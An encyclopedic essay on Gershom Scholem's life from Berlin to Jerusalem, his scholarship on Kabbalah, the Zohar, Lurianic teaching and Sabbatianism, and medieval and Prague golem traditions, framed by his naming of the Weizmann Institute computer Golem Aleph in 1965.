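# Gershom Scholem, the Kabbalah scholar who named and dedicated the computer Golem Aleph

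## Scholem's career from Berlin to Jerusalem

Gershom Scholem (1897–1982) was a German-born Israeli historian who founded the academic study of Jewish mysticism at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He worked from manuscripts and old printed books. In June 1965 the Weizmann Institute, a scientific research centre in Rehovot, dedicated a new computer that Scholem had proposed calling Golem Aleph, "Golem number one". In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure that a sage makes from earth and brings to life with letters or the name of God. The institute adopted the name, and Scholem gave the dedication address.

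Scholem studied Kabbalah, the body of Jewish mystical teaching and texts that took shape in medieval Provence and Spain. The Hebrew word means "tradition" or "reception". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gershom Scholem*, he often pointed to that meaning because it implied that the kabbalists saw themselves as a legitimate part of Jewish tradition and not as revolutionaries. He was also a Zionist, a supporter of the movement for a Jewish national home in Palestine. Geller explains in *Gershom Scholem (1897–1982)* that he opposed Theodor Herzl's political programme for Zionism and followed the journalist Ahad Ha'am, who held that the purpose of a Jewish centre in Palestine was to renew Jewish culture. With this view of Zionism, Scholem regarded editing a forgotten manuscript in Jerusalem as national work.

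### Mathematics, then the Bahir

Scholem, whose parents named him Gerhard, was the youngest of four sons of a Berlin printer, Arthur Scholem. The family put up a Christmas tree and rarely went to synagogue. He turned to Zionism in 1911. He learned Hebrew, studied Talmud, and by 1915 was reading any kabbalistic work he could find, though he admitted he understood very little of it. Early in 1917 he ended a letter to a friend with the postscript "Now everyone is changing their name, now I'm Gershom." Zadoff (2018), in the biography *Gershom Scholem*, interprets the choice as a comment on Germany, because in the Bible Moses gives his son that name after living as a stranger in a foreign land.

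After Gershom and his father, Arthur, argued about Gershom's brother Werner, who faced a court-martial for treason, Arthur gave Gershom 100 marks and put him out of the house. Gershom moved to a boarding house full of Jews from Eastern Europe, which did more for his education than the family home had. Through these circles he got to know the Hebrew writer Shmuel Yosef Agnon, whose stories he translated into German.

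Scholem enrolled at university in Berlin in 1915, where he studied mathematics, philosophy and Hebrew. He later studied mathematical logic at Jena under Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern formal logic. Between the two, the army drafted him and discharged him after two months as temporarily unfit. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gershom Scholem*, he dropped pure mathematics because he decided that he lacked the talent to succeed in it. His decision in 1917 to emigrate to Palestine may also have contributed, since he chose his studies with that in view from then on. When he dedicated the Weizmann Institute's computer in 1965, he still had more training in formal logic than most historians of religion, though he had learned it decades before electronic computers existed.

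His interest in philosophy lasted longer, largely because of Walter Benjamin, the critic and philosopher, his closest intellectual partner in these years. In Bern the two read the philosopher Hermann Cohen's theory of experience and found it disappointingly narrow because it confined experience to what science can handle. They wanted a theory that also covered history, religion and, above all, language. Scholem's later habit of treating Kabbalah primarily as a matter of texts and their language came partly from those conversations.

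In October 1919 he went to Munich, where he wrote his doctoral dissertation, an annotated translation of the *Bahir*, the "Book of Illumination", which he regarded as the first book of Kabbalah. He worked from a manuscript in the Bavarian state collection, defended the thesis in January 1922 with the highest distinction, and published it the following year. By then he was teaching kabbalistic texts in Frankfurt, at a school for adult Jewish education founded by the philosopher Franz Rosenzweig.

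### The library and the university

Scholem landed at Jaffa on 20 September 1923, the Day of Atonement, with no settled plan for earning a living. Within a week of reaching Jerusalem he had offers to teach mathematics at the teachers' college and to work as a librarian in the Hebrew department of the national library. He took the library job, which paid less, because it let him spend the day on subjects that interested him and because, he wrote later, he feared that pupils would laugh at his "Berlin-accent Hebrew".

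The post suited his research well. He catalogued the collection's Kabbalistic manuscripts, which few people wanted and fewer could read. Outside working hours he bought Kabbalistic books for himself. He lived at the edge of Meah Shearim, a quarter full of old Hebrew books, where works of Kabbalah sold for very little, and he had almost no competition until other collectors became interested.

The Hebrew University opened on 1 April 1925, a few months after its Institute for Jewish Studies. The institute was supposed to draw the leading scholars of the day, but some did not want to live in Jerusalem, and internal Jewish politics kept out others who did. Zadoff shows that this left room for younger people. Scholem had an influential supporter in Hayim Nahman Bialik, the most celebrated Hebrew poet of the time. In July 1925 he sent Bialik a research plan, in which he wrote that seventy per cent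 of the important kabbalistic texts existed only in manuscripts scattered across the world, and that nobody could write the history of Kabbalah until someone had found, dated and edited them. The university appointed him lecturer about three months later. He kept his job at the library, which he held for roughly four years in all, until the lectureship became a full-time post. In 1933 he became the university's first professor of Jewish mysticism. *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism*, the survey that made his name abroad, grew out of lectures in New York in 1938 and appeared in 1941. He later served as dean of the university's Faculty of Humanities and twice as head of the institute.

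### Looted books

His best-documented public task came in 1946. The Nazis had plundered Jewish libraries across Europe, and the American army had gathered the books it found in its zone of Germany, more than a million and a half, in a five-storey warehouse at Offenbach, near Frankfurt. Many had no living owner. In most countries the state inherits the property of people who die without heirs, and under this rule Germany stood to inherit the books of Jews it had murdered. The Hebrew University wanted recognition as trustee for these books, and in January it chose Scholem and the librarian Avraham Yaari to go and look for them.

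They left in April without permission to enter Germany. The Americans turned them down in early May, and Yaari went home. Scholem waited, and went through Zurich to Prague, where he persuaded the leaders of the Jewish communities to send Jerusalem the German books that had ended up in the Theresienstadt concentration camp. He received a visa for Germany in June and travelled in an American uniform, posing as an educator for the Joint Distribution Committee, a Jewish relief organisation.

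When Scholem reached Offenbach in July, the depot had already sent more than a million items back to their countries of origin and packed most of the rest in crates. "We are entirely too late," he noted in his diary. He sorted what was still accessible and put the rarest manuscripts and books into five crates, but the American authorities refused to let him take them. On New Year's Eve, months after Scholem had gone home, an American army chaplain named Herbert Friedman signed the crates out under another man's name, as a loan to the camps for displaced persons, and hid them in a shipment bound for Palestine. Scholem had asked Friedman for help but did not know what Friedman had done until the shipment was on its way. An American military newspaper later reported that the crates held 1,100 items worth between three and five million dollars. Scholem answered that there were about 350, worth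 perhaps 10,000 dollars. The American consulate listed 378. After some months of telegrams, the consulate left the items in Jerusalem with the university as trustee, and they are still in the National Library.

Scholem came home ill and depressed, thinking the mission a failure, but it achieved more than he thought. His contacts in Prague brought many more books to Jerusalem. He had seen at Offenbach that the books stayed in Germany while Jewish institutions competed, and he persuaded his colleagues to drop their claim to be sole trustee for the Jewish people. He became vice chairman of the joint organisation that took over the work. It sent 85 per cent of what it distributed to the United States and Israel.

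### Eranos

While waiting in Zurich for a flight to Prague, Scholem spent his evenings with followers of the psychologist Carl Gustav Jung, and on 27 May he met Jung himself. He had heard about Jung's earlier sympathies with the Nazis and asked one of the followers about them. Her defence of Jung persuaded him that the charge was probably fair. He nevertheless often attended the Eranos conferences between 1949 and 1979 at Ascona, in southern Switzerland, where Jung's associates met with scholars of religion.

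Scholem's students in Jerusalem read Hebrew and Aramaic, but at the Eranos meetings in Ascona he had to explain Kabbalah in German to people who knew myths and symbols from other religions, so he presented it as one form of religious symbolism among several. His 1953 lecture on the golem was one of these talks. By the 1960s he was also known in Germany well beyond the universities. When the editors of a memorial volume asked him in 1964 to write about the German-Jewish "dialogue" before the Holocaust, he replied that no such dialogue had ever taken place, since the Germans had spoken to Jews only on the assumption that they would stop being Jews.

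When Scholem spoke at Rehovot in June 1965, he was a senior public figure at the end of his teaching career. Some accounts say he retired that year, but Zadoff dates his retirement to 1966.

### A one-way journey?

Scholem described his emigration in his memoir *From Berlin to Jerusalem*, which he published in 1977. The book ends in 1925 with his appointment at the Hebrew University, as if the appointment completed the journey and left nothing more to explain.

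Much of the evidence supports his account. He decided to emigrate in 1917 and did so in 1923, ten years before Hitler came to power, so he did not go as a refugee from the Nazis. He lived in Jerusalem for the rest of his life. In 1972 he told his brother Reinhold that he had turned away from any German feeling by 1913 at the latest, but he wrote this while preparing the memoir, and it reflects the same hindsight. Letters from the 1930s are better evidence. In 1933 he complained to Benjamin that hearing so much German on the streets of Palestine made him want to withdraw further into Hebrew. A year later he balked at letting the Schocken publishing house in Berlin bring out his planned general work on Kabbalah in German first. He wrote that a Hebrew University professor who did that would expose himself to a charge of disloyalty.

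Zadoff, drawing on Scholem's letters and diaries, argues that his path also led back from Jerusalem to Berlin. As evidence, he cites a letter Scholem wrote in December 1924 to Werner Kraft, a friend in Germany. In his memoir, Scholem printed the part about his excitement at being in Palestine but left out the part where he called its intellectuals stupid and said how much he suffered from what was happening to the Hebrew language there. The omission shows that he tidied the story, but it hardly shows that he wanted to go back, since he could have been disappointed in Jerusalem without missing Berlin.

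Scholem still relied on German publishers after he emigrated. In June 1925 he told the philosopher Martin Buber that there was nowhere in Palestine to print scholarly work on Kabbalah. His first full account of the subject was an article in the *Encyclopaedia Judaica*, a Berlin project of 1928 to 1934. The article was as long as a book, and he got it printed uncut by threatening to withdraw it. Schocken published him in Berlin until the Nazis closed the firm at the end of 1938. Sources disagree about the language in which he wrote *Major Trends*. According to Geller, he composed it in German and had it translated, but according to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he wrote the lectures in English.

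Before the war Scholem had little choice but to publish in Germany, because the presses and the readers were there. After 1949 he had an international reputation and publishers in Jerusalem and New York, but he still returned to writing and speaking in German, at Ascona, on German radio, and with the Frankfurt publisher Suhrkamp, where he helped bring Benjamin's writings to German readers. He was addressing Germans when he denied that Germans and Jews had ever had a dialogue. His memoir of the one-way journey to Jerusalem came out in German five years before Hebrew. Zadoff concludes that he was both an Israeli scholar and a German writer, and the evidence supports this, at least for the postwar decades. Scholem never lived in Germany again, but he still published there and later became famous there. His memoir ends in 1925, so it doesn't cover this.

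Israel and Germany both honoured Scholem. He had already won the Israel Prize when he became president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 1968. The Jewish Book Council's *Gershom Scholem* (2018), a review of another biography, opens with his promise, made when accepting an invitation to lecture in 1981, to present himself as a Jew, an Israeli, a Berliner and a scholar of Kabbalah. That winter he returned to Berlin, where he was born, as one of the first fellows of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a new institute for advanced study. He fell ill during the fellowship, could not return to it after a visit home, and died in Jerusalem on 21 February 1982. His gravestone there describes him as a man of the Third Aliyah, the wave of immigration that ended in 1923, which distinguishes him from the German Jews who were forced to emigrate ten years later.

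## Kabbalah as a subject for historians

When Scholem began his research, the Wissenschaft des Judentums, or "Science of Judaism", was about a century old. This school of German-speaking Jewish scholars applied history and philology, the critical study of texts, to Jewish sources. Leopold Zunz and the bibliographer Moritz Steinschneider set its standards, and Abraham Geiger and the historian Heinrich Graetz brought it a wide readership. Scholem adopted these scholars' methods but, for most of his life, criticized how they had used them.

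### A decent burial

Scholem thought that these scholars had studied Judaism as if it were dead, and had made it seem far more rational than it was. He liked to quote Steinschneider's remark that all they could do for Judaism was give it a "decent burial". Graetz regarded Kabbalah as a symptom of decay. In 1922 Scholem visited Philipp Bloch, an elderly rabbi in Berlin who had published on Kabbalah and owned a large collection of kabbalistic works. Scholem remarked on how much Bloch must have read. *Gershom Scholem and the Mystical Dimension of Jewish History* (Dan, 1987) gives Bloch's reply as "Do I also have to read this junk?"

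In *Gershom Scholem's Critical Appropriation of Wissenschaft des Judentums and the Necessary Fiction*, Stair compares two of Scholem's attacks. In a Hebrew newspaper article of 1944, Scholem praised the rigour of Zunz and Steinschneider but described their work as a procession around the dead. He was harsher about Geiger and Graetz, who he thought had cut out whatever looked irrational, including Kabbalah, to make Judaism acceptable to nineteenth-century Europe. He was milder in London in 1959, when he told a Jewish audience that the omissions were an understandable result of the struggle for equal rights. In 1978 he said he regretted having adapted his ideas "for the Philistines".

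The charge of neglect was somewhat unfair. Kessler describes how the rabbi Adolf Jellinek, who lived in Leipzig from 1842 to 1856, worked on the Spanish kabbalists and on the authorship of the Zohar, the central book of Kabbalah. Scholem himself conceded in *Major Trends in Jewish Mysticism* (1941) that the hostile critics had often been right, "though not for the reasons they themselves gave".

Stair points out a weakness in Scholem's own position as well. Scholem blamed his predecessors for letting politics into their scholarship, yet he credited the Zionist movement with allowing historians to see Jewish history "from within". This matters little when he dates a manuscript, because anyone can check the evidence, but it matters more when he explains how Kabbalah affected the Jewish people over five centuries.

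### Who wrote the Zohar?

Much of Scholem's work was finding manuscripts, comparing copies, and establishing who wrote a text, when and where. He published a bibliography of Kabbalah in 1927 and a catalogue of the Jerusalem library's kabbalistic manuscripts in 1930. Dan counts more than 40 volumes and nearly 700 studies by Scholem, about 95 per cent of them on the history of Jewish mysticism. "All I found were scattered, shabby pages, and I transformed them into history," Scholem once said. He treated a mystical treatise as historical evidence of what its author had read, whom he was arguing with and what his community had been through.

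The Zohar was Scholem's hardest problem of attribution. Most of it purports to record the sayings of Simeon bar Yohai, a rabbi of second-century Palestine, and his companions. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Zohar and Kabbalah* describes it as a body of literature under one title, which fills five volumes in the printed editions. It appeared in Spain only at the end of the thirteenth century, when the Castilian kabbalist Moses de León was circulating it. De León had either obtained ancient writings or written new ones under Simeon's revered name, and Graetz was sure that he had written them.

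Scholem devoted his first lecture at the Hebrew University, in 1925, to refuting Graetz's conclusion that de León wrote the Zohar. He believed then that the work preserved authentic ancient traditions, but he changed his mind after examining its language and sources. The Aramaic matches no dialect spoken in Palestine. The author assembled it from the Babylonian Talmud and an Aramaic translation of the Bible, and he slipped into the grammar of medieval Hebrew. He also made mistakes about the geography of Palestine, and his ideas and phrasing recur in Hebrew books that de León wrote under his own name. By 1938 Scholem had accepted that de León wrote at least the main body of the work.

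The historian David Myers interprets the 1925 lecture as a son's rebellion against his scholarly fathers, which Scholem outgrew as he became more secure. Stair doubts this, because Scholem was still attacking Graetz's methods in his mid-sixties. A simpler explanation is that he had read more of the texts by 1938. Later scholars have kept Scholem's dating of the Zohar but revised his view of who wrote it. The Jewish Theological Seminary's *Exploring Kabbalah Episode 4* presents the Zohar as a collaboration between de León and fellow kabbalists, including Joseph Gikatilla.

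### Gnostics or rabbis

Scholem set out his account of how Kabbalah began in *Origins of the Kabbalah*, which exists in different German, Hebrew and English versions. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he argued that Kabbalah was a medieval creation that took shape in Provence and then in the Spanish centres of Gerona and Castile. In his account, the kabbalists were protesting against Jewish philosophers who had made God so remote and abstract that believers could hardly approach him. They described how divine power descends into the world and how each commandment of Jewish law relates to that descent. They drew on Neoplatonism, the late Greek philosophy in which everything flows from a single source, and on Gnosticism, an ancient religious current that set a hidden, saving God against the inferior maker of this world. Scholem suggested that parts of the *Bahir*, the subject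 of his dissertation, went back to unknown groups of Jewish Gnostics.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Scholem, Daniel Weidner traces Scholem's interest in myth to German biblical scholars who looked for pagan myths beneath the text of the Bible. Scholem believed that Judaism had removed its myths to keep its idea of God pure, and that Kabbalah brought them back.

Moshe Idel, a professor at the Hebrew University, challenged this in *Kabbalah: New Perspectives* (1988), six years after Scholem's death. According to My Jewish Learning's *Challenging the Master*, a 1990 article first published in an Orthodox magazine, Idel thinks Kabbalah grew out of rabbinic Judaism. He suggests that the Gnostics may have borrowed from Jews where Gnostic and kabbalistic texts resemble each other, and finds support for this in the Gnostic books found at Nag Hammadi, Egypt, in 1945. He also asks why great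 rabbis would have adopted a doctrine they knew to be heretical. In *Rabbinism versus Kabbalism* (1991), Idel adds that historians should test the kabbalists' own claim to an ancient Jewish tradition before they turn to Gnosticism for an explanation.

Scholem had a partial answer to the question about heresy. In *Major Trends* he wrote of "old Jewish Gnostics" who formed fraternities in the time of the Talmud, so he didn't regard all Gnosticism as foreign to Judaism. But he never identified the groups that supposedly carried such ideas to medieval Provence. Idel has to account for the same gap of roughly a thousand years, and his proposal that early traditions survived by word of mouth is also hard to document. Idel does have the advantage that Jews were copying and teaching rabbinic texts throughout that time.

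### Is "mysticism" the right word?

*Major Trends* places Kabbalah in a longer history. It starts with the visionaries of late antiquity, who described the soul's ascent to God's throne, and continues through the German pietists of the twelfth century and the Spanish kabbalist Abraham Abulafia to the Zohar, Isaac Luria, Sabbatianism and Hasidism. In the opening lecture, Scholem explained that mystics look for a hidden way across the gulf between God and human beings. In the age of myth, people had met gods everywhere in nature. The great monotheistic religions opened the gulf, which only revelation and prayer could cross. Mystics accept that it exists. They usually stay inside their religion, so they give its old texts new meanings.

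Boaz Huss, an Israeli scholar of Kabbalah, argues that "mysticism" is a modern theological concept that scholars imposed on kabbalists who had no such idea. The concept, he says, assumes that people in all religions have the same kind of encounter with the divine. Dan, though an admirer of Scholem, supplies some evidence for Huss's argument by noting that the term "Jewish mysticism" seldom appears in Scholem's writings of the 1920s and became central only with the New York lectures of 1938.

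Scholem saw part of the difficulty. He said in those lectures that there were almost as many definitions of mysticism as writers on it, and that many Jewish mystics had never described their experience as union with God. "There is no mysticism as such," he wrote, only the mysticism of a particular religion. But he thought these mysticisms had something in common, and Huss's objection applies to that belief. A historian who drops the word "mysticism" can keep all of Scholem's dates and attributions, but needs another reason to put the throne visionaries and the Hasidim in the same book.

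Idel makes the opposite criticism, that Scholem paid too little attention to experience. In Idel's view, kabbalists wrote even their most theoretical works for people trying to live by them, but Scholem read these works as systems of ideas. Scholem also neglected magic and ritual practice. Huss points out that Scholem was reluctant to deal with the kabbalists living in Palestine in his own day, though he had lodged on the edge of Meah Shearim and bought his books there.

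### From the expulsion to Safed

Scholem's best-known argument connects the Spanish expulsion of 1492 to the Jewish Enlightenment of the eighteenth century. It begins with the claim that the expulsion changed the focus of Kabbalah. Until then, he held, Kabbalah had belonged to small circles who thought more about how the world began than about how it would end. Philosophy, its main rival, offered the exiles no comfort and had made conversion easier to excuse, since a convert could say that only inner belief mattered. In his account, Kabbalah then replaced philosophy as the common theology of the Jews, and exile and redemption became its main themes.

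Isaac Luria, who taught at Safed in Galilee from 1570 until his death in 1572, expressed these themes in a myth. While God was creating the world, the vessels meant to hold the divine light broke. Sparks of the light fell among the forces of evil, which kabbalists call husks. Jews free the sparks by keeping the commandments and praying with the right intention, and when they have freed the last one, creation will be whole and the messiah will come. The Hebrew word for this repair is *tikkun*. In Luria's myth the whole universe is in exile, so the dispersion of the Jews is part of a much larger disorder, and each Jew can help end it.

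Idel points out that no surviving record of Luria's teaching mentions the expulsion. He adds that the themes of catastrophe and redemption already appear in kabbalistic works from decades or centuries before 1492. The dates also fit Scholem's theory poorly, because Luria began teaching at Safed 78 years after the expulsion. Scholem's defenders can answer that a myth doesn't have to name the event behind it, and that an old theme can gain new force after a disaster. That may be true, but then very little evidence could count against the theory.

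Weidner notes that Scholem, like many of his contemporaries, compared Hitler's rise to power with the expulsion of the Jews from Spain in 1492. The comparison may help explain why the expulsion became so important to him in the 1930s, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about it.

### How far had Luria's teaching spread?

In 1665 a young kabbalist, Nathan of Gaza, announced that Sabbatai Sevi, a Jew from Izmir, was the messiah. Within about a year the news had set off a religious revival in Jewish communities from Yemen to Amsterdam. In his largest book, *Sabbatai Sevi* (Hebrew 1957, English 1973), Scholem tried to explain why the claim spread so far. He thought that poverty and persecution could not be the main cause, because prosperous and safe communities joined in too. He argued that the communities had Lurianic Kabbalah in common, which had reached a broad public between roughly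 1620 and 1640. It had taught people to expect redemption soon and to feel that they were helping to bring it about.

The weakest part of Scholem's argument is the claim that Luria's teaching had spread widely before Sevi's messianic revival. Idel holds that Jews everywhere revered Luria as a saint while only a small elite knew his doctrines. Scholem's own count supports Idel, since only seven or eight of the many kabbalistic books printed between 1572 and 1632 dealt with Luria's teaching. Luria's followers also restricted the copying of the main manuscripts. The historian Meir Benayahu dated the arrival of Lurianic Kabbalah in North Africa to 1670, several years after the revival, yet Morocco was one of the places where Sevi kept a considerable following. Two leading Lurianic kabbalists of the time, Nathan Shapira of Jerusalem and Jacob Zemah, rejected Sevi's claim to be the messiah.

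Dan, who defends Scholem, replies that popular books on ethics carried Luria's symbols to the wider public. Idel answers that the Lurianic authors wrote even their simpler books for a few readers, and that nobody has shown that preachers passed the ideas on in sermons. On the evidence so far, Idel is probably right about the general public. But Luria's teaching does help explain Nathan of Gaza, who built his theology on it. A few trained kabbalists may have given the movement its ideas, while most people joined out of a much older hope for a messiah.

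### The messiah converts

In September 1666 the Ottoman authorities forced Sevi to choose between Islam and death, and he became a Muslim. Many of his followers stopped believing in him, but a large number did not, and groups of believers survived for about 150 years. Any explanation of the movement has to account for why these believers remained.

Scholem had tried to do so twenty years before the biography, in the essay "Redemption Through Sin". The Seforim Blog's *Half Faith, Half Heresy* (2025) traces its first printing to a Hebrew volume of 1937, though some accounts date it to 1936. Earlier historians had dismissed the sects that survived the conversion as frauds or madmen. In the essay, first translated into English as *The Holiness of Sin*, Scholem replied that diagnosing the leaders could not explain why thousands of sincere people had followed them.

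His explanation starts with the experience of those people in 1665 and 1666, when they believed they were already living in a redeemed world. Lurianic Kabbalah had prepared them for an inner renewal more than an outer one, and everybody assumed that the two would arrive together. When the messiah converted, outer events contradicted their inner experience, and each believer had to decide which to trust. Those who trusted their experience concluded that the conversion needed an explanation.

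They explained this through Luria's sparks. The last sparks lay so deep in the realm of evil that no ordinary righteous person could reach them, so the messiah had to descend there himself by converting. Abraham Cardozo, one of the movement's chief theologians, came from a family of Marranos, Jews in Spain and Portugal who had accepted baptism under pressure and kept their Judaism in secret. He wrote that the messiah was fated to "become a Marrano like me". Scholem thought the doctrine could never have taken hold without people who had lived such a double life.

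Sevi's followers then disagreed about whether to imitate him. Moderates remained observant Jews and kept their faith in him private. Radicals taught that breaking the law of the Torah was now the true way to fulfil it. One group in Salonika converted to Islam in 1683, and Jacob Frank's followers in Poland became Catholics in 1759. Scholem called Frank depraved and unscrupulous, but he insisted that the movement was Jewish to the end. His politics plainly shaped what he was looking for in it, since he also said that the experience of Zionism had helped historians to see in the movement a search for a healthier national life.

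Sevi's believers did use Luria's ideas to make sense of his conversion, and Scholem could quote them doing it. This supports part of Scholem's theory, but the believers worked out the doctrine after the conversion, so it can't explain why so many Jews had accepted Sevi in the first place. The Marranos also give Scholem a more direct connection between Spain and Sabbatianism than the one he drew through Safed, and Idel's objection that Luria never mentioned the expulsion doesn't apply to it.

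### Hasidism and the Enlightenment

Scholem thought that Sabbatianism, though it failed, had shaped what came after it in two directions. Hasidism, the revival that spread through the Jews of Eastern Europe in the eighteenth century, attracted the same sort of inspired people as Sabbatianism had. According to Scholem, it succeeded because it made these people restrain themselves, kept them within the community, and took the urgency out of the hope for a messiah. He described Luria's teaching, Sabbatianism and Hasidism as three stages of one process.

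He argued, more boldly, that Sabbatianism helped prepare the way for the Haskalah, the Jewish Enlightenment, and for Reform Judaism, which gave up much of traditional law in the nineteenth century. Secret Sabbatians in Central Europe kept observing that law after they had stopped believing in it, and once they lost faith in Sevi or Frank too, little held them to the old way of life. Scholem pointed to Prossnitz in Moravia, a stronghold of both Sabbatianism and the Haskalah, and to Jonas Wehle, who led the Prague Sabbatians after 1790 and admired Sevi and the Enlightenment philosopher Moses Mendelssohn equally. In 1799 Frank's followers in Offenbach sent Jewish communities a letter in red ink urging them to join "the holy religion of Edom". Officials who intercepted copies noticed the many references to a man called Jacob and suspected a plot by the Jacobins, the French revolutionaries. Scholem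 thought the officials were right in a way they didn't understand, because Frank's followers did long for the old order to fall.

The historian Jacob Katz objected that Scholem had no adequate evidence for Sabbatian influence on Reform in Hungary. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry accepts the criticism and allows that the link may be impossible to prove, but still finds it curious that Sabbatians and early Reformers lived so near each other. Scholem said that documents were missing because rabbis had burned the sect's writings and its descendants had destroyed what was left. The philosopher Fritz Mauthner recalled that in the 1820s or 1830s emissaries of the sect came to his grandfather in Bohemia and took his papers and a picture of "the Lady".

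Such stories explain why proof might be lacking, but they can't replace it. Scholem also admitted that the leaders of Mendelssohn's school were not Sabbatians and owed nothing to mysticism. His evidence shows that some families in Prague and Moravia went from Sabbatianism to the Enlightenment, but not that the Enlightenment depended on them.

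## What Scholem meant by a golem

Scholem lectured on the golem at Ascona in 1953 and published the lecture first in German. The English version, "The Idea of the Golem", appeared in his book *On the Kabbalah and Its Symbolism* in 1965. Later scholars of the golem start from this work, including those who disagree with him. He also wrote a shorter encyclopedia entry on the subject, which Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem* reprints. There he notes that many peoples have believed magic can create living beings. He thought the Jewish golem grew out of a belief that speech and letters have the power to create.

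### From Adam to Rava's man

The word "golem" occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where the speaker tells God, "Your eyes saw my unformed limbs." The Hebrew for "my unformed limbs" is *golmi*, "my golem". The rabbis of the Talmud used the word for anything unfinished, and they applied it to Adam. Sefaria's *The Golem*, a collection of texts in translation, includes their timetable for his first day. God gathers the dust in the first hour, shapes it into a golem in the second, stretches out the limbs in the third and puts in a soul in the fourth. A golem here is a body that does not yet have a soul. In another legend Adam, still in this state, sees all the generations to come. Scholem took this as a hint that the earth Adam came from had a hidden power of its own.

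A human maker first appears in a story of a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud. Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zera concludes that one of his colleagues made the man and says, "Return to your dust." The Talmud then tells of two rabbis who studied together every Sabbath eve, created a calf and ate it. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, interprets the passage as a joke about human ambition, since it starts with talk of creating worlds and ends with two rabbis eating a calf.

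### 231 pairs of letters

The two rabbis with the calf were studying Sefer Yetzirah, the "Book of Creation", or perhaps another work with a similar title. Scholars disagree about when and where the surviving Sefer Yetzirah was written. In it, God creates the world from the numbers one to ten and the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, which he carves, weighs and combines.

Medieval readers worked with the letters in pairs. Each of the 22 letters can go with any of the other 21, which gives 22 × 21 = 462 arrangements, or 231 different pairs if alef-bet and bet-alef count as one. The order of the letters also matters. Sefer Yetzirah gives the example of a Hebrew word for "delight", which spells "plague" when its letters are rearranged.

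The book ends with Abraham repeating what God did, but it gives no instructions for making a man. In a later version of the story, which Judah ben Barzillai of Barcelona quoted in the early twelfth century, Abraham studies the book alone and understands nothing. A heavenly voice asks, "Are you trying to set yourself up as my equal?" and tells him to find a companion. He studies with Noah's son Shem for three years, until they know how to create a world. The calf also appears in this tradition, but when the rabbis slaughter it they forget everything they have learned. Scholem took this to show that the purpose of such creation was contemplation.

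The best-known instructions come from Eleazar of Worms (c. 1176–1238), one of the German pietists. The participants must purify themselves, dress in white and never work alone. They take soil from an unploughed place in the mountains, knead it with fresh water and form it into a body. Then they recite the letter combinations over each limb, using the letter that Sefer Yetzirah assigns to it. Other instructions have them walk round the figure "as in a dance" until it rises. To undo it, they walk the other way and recite the letters in reverse. According to Scholem, it was in Eleazar's circle that "golem" first became the fixed name for such a creature. The kabbalist Abraham Abulafia warned that if the reciter mispronounced a letter, the matching limb of his own body would move out of place.

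Some legends have a simpler way of ending a golem's life. The maker writes the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth"), spelled alef, mem, tav, on the golem's forehead. Erasing the alef leaves *met* ("dead").

In one thirteenth-century story the golem erases the alef himself. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study Sefer Yetzirah for three years and create a man with "The Lord God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand. The man scrapes off the alef, and Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why. The man answers with a parable about an architect who taught two men his craft, only for them to undercut his prices and take his customers. If people can make men, he says, others will say that there is no God but these two. He tells them to write the alphabets backwards, and when they do, he turns to dust.

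### The rite and the servant

Scholem's central claim was that these medieval texts and the later legends describe different things. He held that for the German pietists, making a golem was a rite that brought on ecstasy at the end of a course of study. Once the figure had risen, the rite had achieved its purpose, and the participants returned the figure to the earth. He found no early source in which anyone put a golem to practical use. Stories of golems that worked for their makers began among German Jews in the fifteenth century, and one writer reported that by the seventeenth everybody was telling them.

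In these legends the servant also becomes dangerous. The first such stories are about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm in Poland who died in 1583. His descendant Jacob Emden recorded that the golem scratched Elijah's face as Elijah removed the divine name from its forehead. Emden's father, Zvi Hirsch Ashkenazi, asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men required for public prayer, and decided that it couldn't, because Rabbi Zera would not have destroyed Rava's man if the man had been of use. In a version that the folklorist Jakob Grimm printed in 1808, the golem grows so tall that its master can't reach its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls and crushes him.

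Rava's man does no work, which fits Scholem's claim, but the story has no ecstasy or rite either. The man leaves his maker and goes to a rabbi who had no part in making him, so he can hardly be a vision that ends with the ceremony. Scholem dated the mystical rite to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, so the Talmud doesn't refute him. But the idea of an artificial man who walks among other people is much older than the pietists, and later storytellers gave him work to do.

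Scholem inferred the ecstasy mainly from how detailed the instructions for reciting and walking were. But we would also expect detailed instructions from people who believed the clay would get up. The historian David Shyovitz, in a passage on Sefaria, argues that Eleazar wanted more than a mystical experience. Eleazar thought of the world, the year and the human being as three bodies built on the same 22 letters, so making a golem meant making a small world. This explains the soil and water better than Scholem's account does, though it doesn't rule out ecstasy.

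Silence was never part of the definition of a golem, though many readers have assumed it was because Rava's man could not answer. Whether a golem could speak depended on its maker's power. Scholem noted that several sources deny golems speech because they have no intellectual soul, but that others allow it. The man made by Jeremiah and Ben Sira argues with them and teaches them how to destroy him. Idel's *Golems and God* describes how Isaac of Acre, a kabbalist of around 1300, reconciled this story with Rava's. Isaac held that most makers, including Rava, could draw down only an animal soul, while Jeremiah and Ben Sira had reached such perfection that they could give their man a speaking one. Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, commenting on the Talmudic passage about Rava in the sixteenth century, took a stricter view and wrote that Rava could not make his own equal, just as God could not create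 another God.

### The forgotten Sabbath

Leopold Weisel printed the most familiar form of the Prague legend in 1847. In the reign of the emperor Rudolf II, Rabbi Loew shapes a servant from clay and brings it to life by putting the *shem*, a slip with the name of God, in its mouth. The golem chops wood, carries water and sweeps the streets, and it needs neither food nor wages. Every Friday before the Sabbath, the rabbi takes out the name so that the golem can rest. One Friday he forgets, and the golem tears down houses, throws rocks and pulls up trees. People run to tell the rabbi, but the Sabbath has begun, and Jewish law forbids him to create or destroy anything. Then they learn that the congregation of the Altneuschul, the city's oldest synagogue, has not yet welcomed the Sabbath, and the rest of Prague follows its time. Loew runs out and pulls the name from the golem's mouth, and the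 golem falls to pieces. He never makes another, and the pieces are still in the synagogue's attic.

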